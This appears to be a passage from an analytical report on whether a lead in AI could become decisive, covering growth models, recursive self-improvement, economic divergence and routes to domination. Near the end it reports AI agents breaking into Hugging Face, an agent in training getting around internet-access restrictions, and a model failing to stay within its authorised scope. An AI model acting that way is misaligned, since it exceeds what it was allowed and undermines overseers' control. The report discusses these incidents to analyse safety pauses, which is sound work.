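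Chinese developers could also train on Chinese chips, and Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to do so. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, thinks 2027 will be critical in showing whether these systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of the leading Western developers. The main obstacle is supply. American export restrictions prevent SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, from buying the best manufacturing equipment, so it may be unable to make enough chips even if Huawei's designs work well.

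## When a lead could become decisive

The best Chinese AI models have been about seven months behind the best American ones on average. Whether a lead that long could let one country or company dominate the rest depends largely on whether progress speeds up before the follower catches up.

### A constant lag when growth accelerates

Let *A* be an actor's capability, and suppose that it grows at the rate

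d*A*/d*t* = *A*^φ.

The exponent φ (phi) measures how much existing capability helps to produce more. If φ is 1, doubling an actor's capability doubles the rate at which it gains more, so growth is exponential. If φ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if φ is above 1, each takes less time.

Now suppose that a follower goes through the same levels one period later. When φ is 2 and the leader starts from 0.1, its capability is 1/(10 − *t*) and the follower's is 1/(11 − *t*). The ratio between them is therefore (11 − *t*)/(10 − *t*). When φ is 0.5 and the leader starts from zero, its capability is *t*²/4. The leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's is then:

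| Time | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.72 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 2.72 | 1.20 |
| 9 | 1.27 | 2.72 | 2.00 |
| 9.9 | 1.24 | 2.72 | 11.00 |

For values below 1, the ratio shrinks towards 1. At exactly 1 the ratio stays the same, and above 1 the ratio grows without limit. The follower is one period behind in every cell of the table, so a constant lag is weak evidence of how the gap is changing.

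*The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* applies the accelerating case to national incomes. In its central scenario, slower adoption of AI leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would otherwise have been.

With φ at 2, the leader's capability would become infinite at time 10. Real growth meets limits before then, such as the supply of chips and electricity or the time experiments take. The higher the limit, the larger the gap can get. If growth stops when capability reaches 1, the leader's capability peaks at 2 times the follower's, and if it stops at 10, the peak is 11 times. In both cases the follower reaches the same limit one period after the leader, so the lead is large but brief unless the leader uses that period to stop the follower.

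### How copying can cancel the divergence

The follower in this example learns nothing from the leader. Suppose instead that it also closes the remaining difference at a rate *c* by copying, so that its capability *F* grows at

d*F*/d*t* = *F*² + *c*(*A* − *F*).

The ratio now shrinks as long as *c* is larger than *F*, which is also the follower's growth rate from its own research. Once *F* exceeds *c*, the ratio widens again. Copying at a fixed speed therefore delays the divergence but does not prevent it.

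But if copying speeds up along with everything else, so that *c* always equals *F*, the two effects cancel and the ratio does not change.

| Time | No copying | Copying at a fixed rate of 0.2 | Copying that speeds up with *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 9 | 2.00 | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| 9.9 | 11.00 | 2.13 | 1.10 |

So even in a world of explosive growth, a lead need not become decisive. Kokotajlo doubted that secrets would leak faster just because technology advanced faster. But followers' own AI might help them rediscover what the leader is hiding. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff, points out that a good enough AI could in principle work out a secret about the physical world without any spying. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret, but outside researchers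 found it independently a few years later.

### AI that does AI research

In most industries φ appears to be well below 1, because ideas get harder to find as a field advances. AI research could be an exception if AI does much of it, because better algorithms produce more capable AI, which may then find better algorithms faster.

Tom Cunningham and his co-authors analyse this loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their basic model, φ is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones plus the strength of the loop through AI capabilities. If the direct effect is 0.4, a loop strength of 0.5 gives a φ of 0.9, and progress gradually slows. A loop strength of 0.7 gives a φ of 1.1, which produces what they call self-sustaining acceleration, where progress speeds up even if the developer never adds another researcher or chip.

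Even a laboratory that had automated all its AI research would slow down if each discovery made the next one hard enough to find. A laboratory could also accelerate for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and his co-authors expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably improve the parts of the work that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, before it improves the rest.

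In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) describes research as a set of tasks, some of which AI can do. When AI makes those tasks cheaper, a laboratory with a fixed budget can spend more on the others, but the others still limit how much faster research can go. In the strictest version of the model, where extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another, free and unlimited AI for half the tasks would only double the rate of progress. To make research ten times faster, it would have to do 90% of the tasks. Improving AI at the tasks it already does also brings smaller and smaller gains, so the range of tasks it can do eventually matters more.

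### How strong the feedback was in 2026

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It also reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. Both findings are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led.

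The two findings are consistent in Jones's model. If AI did 26% of the tasks for free, research would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast in the strictest version of the model, and about 1.8 times as fast with milder bottlenecks. The real effect could easily be smaller, because a share of the work is not exactly a share of the tasks and supervised AI is not free.

Cunningham and his co-authors tried to estimate whether the loop was strong enough to sustain itself. Their test multiplies three numbers, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

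- **The return to research.** Algorithms have been getting about three times as efficient each year while research inputs also grew about threefold, which gives a return of 1.
- **The effect of better algorithms on capability.** When algorithms become 2.72 times as efficient, models gain about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the percentage by which research effort rises when models gain one point, and it is the hardest to measure.

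The product exceeds 1 if each point adds about 15% to research effort. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. Anthropic's staff have since reported being about four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the 15% threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

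The fourfold figure is also self-reported, and Cunningham and his co-authors think it is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be only 2–4% per point. On these figures, the feedback exists but falls well short of sustaining itself.

The 15% threshold is uncertain, however. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites another estimate, covering every stage of a model's development, in which algorithms improve tenfold a year. If research inputs still grew threefold, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than that. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

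The feedback also seems to be getting stronger. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about how to proceed with AI research with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models did better 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code does not necessarily mean more progress.

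The speed at which AI models improve cannot settle the question alone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which AI research can pass the threshold for self-amplification before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be rapid without amplifying itself, for instance if developers keep buying more chips. The absence of a sustained doubling is therefore evidence against a large effect so far, but it does not show that φ is below 1.

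When METR surveyed forecasters in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. One reason to doubt such an acceleration is the shortage of computing power for experiments. Another is that AI might speed up only work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. A developer could then pull far ahead in those fields while gaining little in persuasion, strategy or manufacturing.

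### Decisive economic advantage

A country might also pull ahead without AI that improves itself, if its lead in AI made its economy grow faster. In a report for the think tank RAND, Sytsma (2026) uses the title phrase, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, for a lead that keeps widening through economic feedback until the follower can no longer realistically restore the balance. Sytsma does not claim that the leader could coerce anyone, or that the situation would necessarily be permanent.

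His model has a leader and a follower, which may differ in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in their hardware. He measures the gaps as logarithms, so a constant gap means a constant ratio. When hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, the gaps change as follows:

change in quality gap = λₓ × quality gap + β × use gap

change in use gap = ρ × quality gap + λ_z × use gap

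A negative λ means that a gap tends to close by itself, for example through imitation. β measures how much a country learns by using AI, and ρ measures how much its use of AI rises as AI improves. Even if λₓ and λ_z are both negative, the gaps widen when βρ is greater than λₓλ_z.

Suppose that both λs are −0.2 a year and the leader starts with 1.5 times the follower's income, with equal gaps in quality and use. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the income ratio shrinks to 1.06 in 20 years. If they are both 0.3, it grows to about 20. A moderate change in how much a country learns from using AI can therefore make incomes diverge instead of converge.

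Hardware can have a similar effect. A leader that invests its extra income in chips and data centres can use AI more widely, learn more from that use, and earn still more. The gap grows fastest when better AI itself speeds up the leader's further progress (λₓ > 0).

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different settings. In about a fifth of the runs, the lead died away. In about half, the leader had 100 times the follower's income within 20 years. These shares depend heavily on the ranges from which he drew the settings.

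He drew λₓ evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs have built into them the assumption that a lead in AI quality reinforces itself. Roughly 78% of those runs reached the 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. Someone who thought self-reinforcing progress was 10% likely, and accepted the rest of the model, would put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13%.

The other settings also favour divergence. No data exist on β and ρ, so Sytsma drew both from between 0 and 1, which makes βρ 0.25 on average. The strongest closing forces he allowed give a λₓλ_z of only 0.11. He acknowledges that if followers caught up faster as the gap widened, a gap that would otherwise grow without limit would become very large but stay finite. The simulations therefore show how a decisive economic advantage could arise, but they provide little evidence about how likely it is.

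A 100-fold gap opening in 20 years would have no historical precedent. It would require a growth difference of about 26 percentage points a year, whereas Western incomes grew only about 0.7 points a year faster than those of the rest of the world between 1820 and 2000. Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the White House Council of Economic Advisers described signs of a widening global gap comparable to the one the Industrial Revolution caused. The council works for the president whose policies it was praising, and signs of faster investment or growth do not yet show that a lead is self-reinforcing.

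The AI industry gives a better early test. The leading Chinese developers earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, although their models are only months behind. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an online summary of the RAND report, argues that a follower can match the leader's models without matching its infrastructure or its use of AI. A single year's revenue gap can't show which way the ratio will move. Sytsma's theory will look stronger if the ratio keeps growing while the lag in models stays the same, and weaker if Chinese revenues catch up.

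Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* concludes that accelerating growth could give the leading country more than 99% of world output, but only if that country tried hard to make this happen. Deliberate effort would be needed because the ordinary way to profit from AI is to sell it, which makes the customers' economies grow too.

Sytsma tested how a follower might respond to the divergence, using policies that begin when the leader's income is five times the follower's. A strong package that slowed the leader's research and its expansion of hardware prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12% of the runs with it. Earlier action worked better. Sytsma implemented these policies by changing the model's settings, but a real country with a fifth of its rival's income might have no way to impose them.

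### From better AI to domination

An actor with much better AI than its rivals would still have to turn it into control over them.

**Factories, energy and weapons.** Physical construction takes longer than most leads in AI have lasted. Sytsma cites estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. Local opposition in the United States also got at least 20 data centres cancelled in the first three months of 2026. AI might shorten construction times, but a developer seven months ahead would need to shorten them a great deal.

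A new weapon also needs testing, and it may fail when soldiers first use it. Richard Danzig, a former American navy secretary interviewed by Pruet and colleagues, compares a military that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. But Pruet and colleagues also describe ways a modest lead in AI could matter a lot in war. Some plans look attractive for several moves but turn out to be traps, and a side that can see ten moves ahead would avoid a trap that a side seeing only nine would walk into.

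**Nuclear deterrents.** A country with nuclear weapons can punish an attacker even while losing the war. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that to escape this, the attacker would have to stop the other country's leaders from ordering a strike, destroy their weapons first, or protect itself well enough to keep the harm from a strike acceptable. Deterrence can also fail if the attacker does not care what happens to its own people.

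Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to destroy because they are hard to find. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress, before the last of the twelve planned American *Columbia*-class submarines had first deployed. They are not predicting this, and nobody has confirmed the breakthroughs in superconducting materials that might make the new sensors practical.

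Even excellent sensors might not be enough. If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of four submarines, and the chances are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one survives, possibly with dozens of warheads. The attacker would also have to deal with missiles on land and in aircraft at the same time, and could never rehearse the whole attack.

**Coalitions and sabotage.** Christiano expects other countries to pool their resources against a leader. According to Pruet and colleagues, a country that is behind has little to gain from attacking if AI's military benefits arrive gradually. But if it expects a rival to gain a sudden and decisive advantage, it may prefer to sabotage the rival's AI projects before that happens, even at the risk of war. *Superintelligence Strategy*, an essay discussed in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, argues that the threat of sabotage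 would stop any country from racing to domination. The threat is believable because data centres are large, fixed and currently vulnerable.

A leader also depends on foreign suppliers. American developers use chips made in Taiwan, so a blockade or an embargo could hurt them without any attack on their own data centres. One commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks even a small country could outgrow everyone else if it was months or years ahead in an intelligence explosion, but only if the others neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong embargo. Forethought's analysis also assumes no military intervention, and for a small country the conclusion depends mostly on that assumption.

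**Theft.** A rival that steals a model's parameters gets the model immediately but still needs chips to run it. With their 16-fold advantage in compute, the leading American developers could run far more copies of a stolen model than their Chinese rivals could. Like Bostrom, the same commenter expects fewer leaks once AI has replaced the human researchers, and adds that the leader's AI would defend its computers better than the follower's AI could attack them. This is plausible late in an intelligence explosion, but a single successful theft before then would still give the rival the model.

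**State control.** A company with such a lead would still be subject to a government with police, courts and an army. Aschenbrenner expects the American government to take over the development of advanced AI to some extent once it recognises the stakes. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a government could redirect its country's computing power in an emergency, because private data centres are of little use to it in a crisis if redirecting them takes months. State control would reduce the risk of domination by a company but could increase the risk of domination by the state, which would add the company's AI to its existing weapons and powers.

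A company could try to avoid this by influencing the government instead of resisting it, as Kokotajlo imagines. Most of the obstacles above protect countries from each other, and less so from someone who gains control from within.

### Spending a lead on caution

A leader can also use its lead to slow down and make its AI safer without being overtaken. AI developers paused some of their work in 2026. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

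In September, OpenAI stopped more of its work after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

These pauses were short, but leads in AI are short too. The median model to top Epoch's index has stayed there for about seven weeks, so a two-week pause can use up more than a quarter of that time. If a company pauses for longer than its lead, a less cautious competitor may reach the same dangerous capability first, and the pause will have delayed that capability only by the length of the lead. The company also loses customers and revenue, and perhaps some of the researchers who would have done the safety work.

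Accelerating growth makes the timing worse for a leader that stops. In the example with φ at 2, a leader that stops at time 9 is twice as capable as its follower, but the follower catches up one period later. If the leader stays stopped any longer, the follower enters the steepest part of the curve first.

A leader could instead keep training and move some of its computing power to safety research. At the growth rates assumed in *Meek Models*, the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year. Permanently giving up a quarter of it would cause a one-time delay of about 1.3 months, and giving up half would cause a delay of about 3.2 months. The delay could be longer because the leader would also have less compute for the experiments that improve its algorithms, but it would still be well short of the seven-month lead over Chinese developers. A pause in training that caused the same 1.3-month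 delay could last only 1.3 months, while the shift to safety research would be permanent.

Companies can slow down for longer without losing their lead if they do it together. A single American company may be only weeks ahead of the next one, but the group is about seven months ahead of its Chinese competitors. If every American developer at the frontier paused for three months, none would lose ground to another, and they would still be about four months ahead of the Chinese developers. Copying would help the Chinese developers reach the level where the Americans had stopped, but they would have to rely on their own research to go beyond it.

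Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for coordination of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Admitting evaluators was the only step Anthropic committed to take without waiting for others, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. A company can admit evaluators without losing much of its lead, but it would lose far more by slowing down unless its competitors did the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

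An agreement with China would allow a longer slowdown, but each side would need to know that the other was keeping to it. A country seven months behind in AI might also refuse because it expected to catch up soon, as the Soviet Union did when it rejected the Baruch Plan. It would have more reason to agree if it feared that the leader was about to pull away for good, but the leader would then have more to give up.
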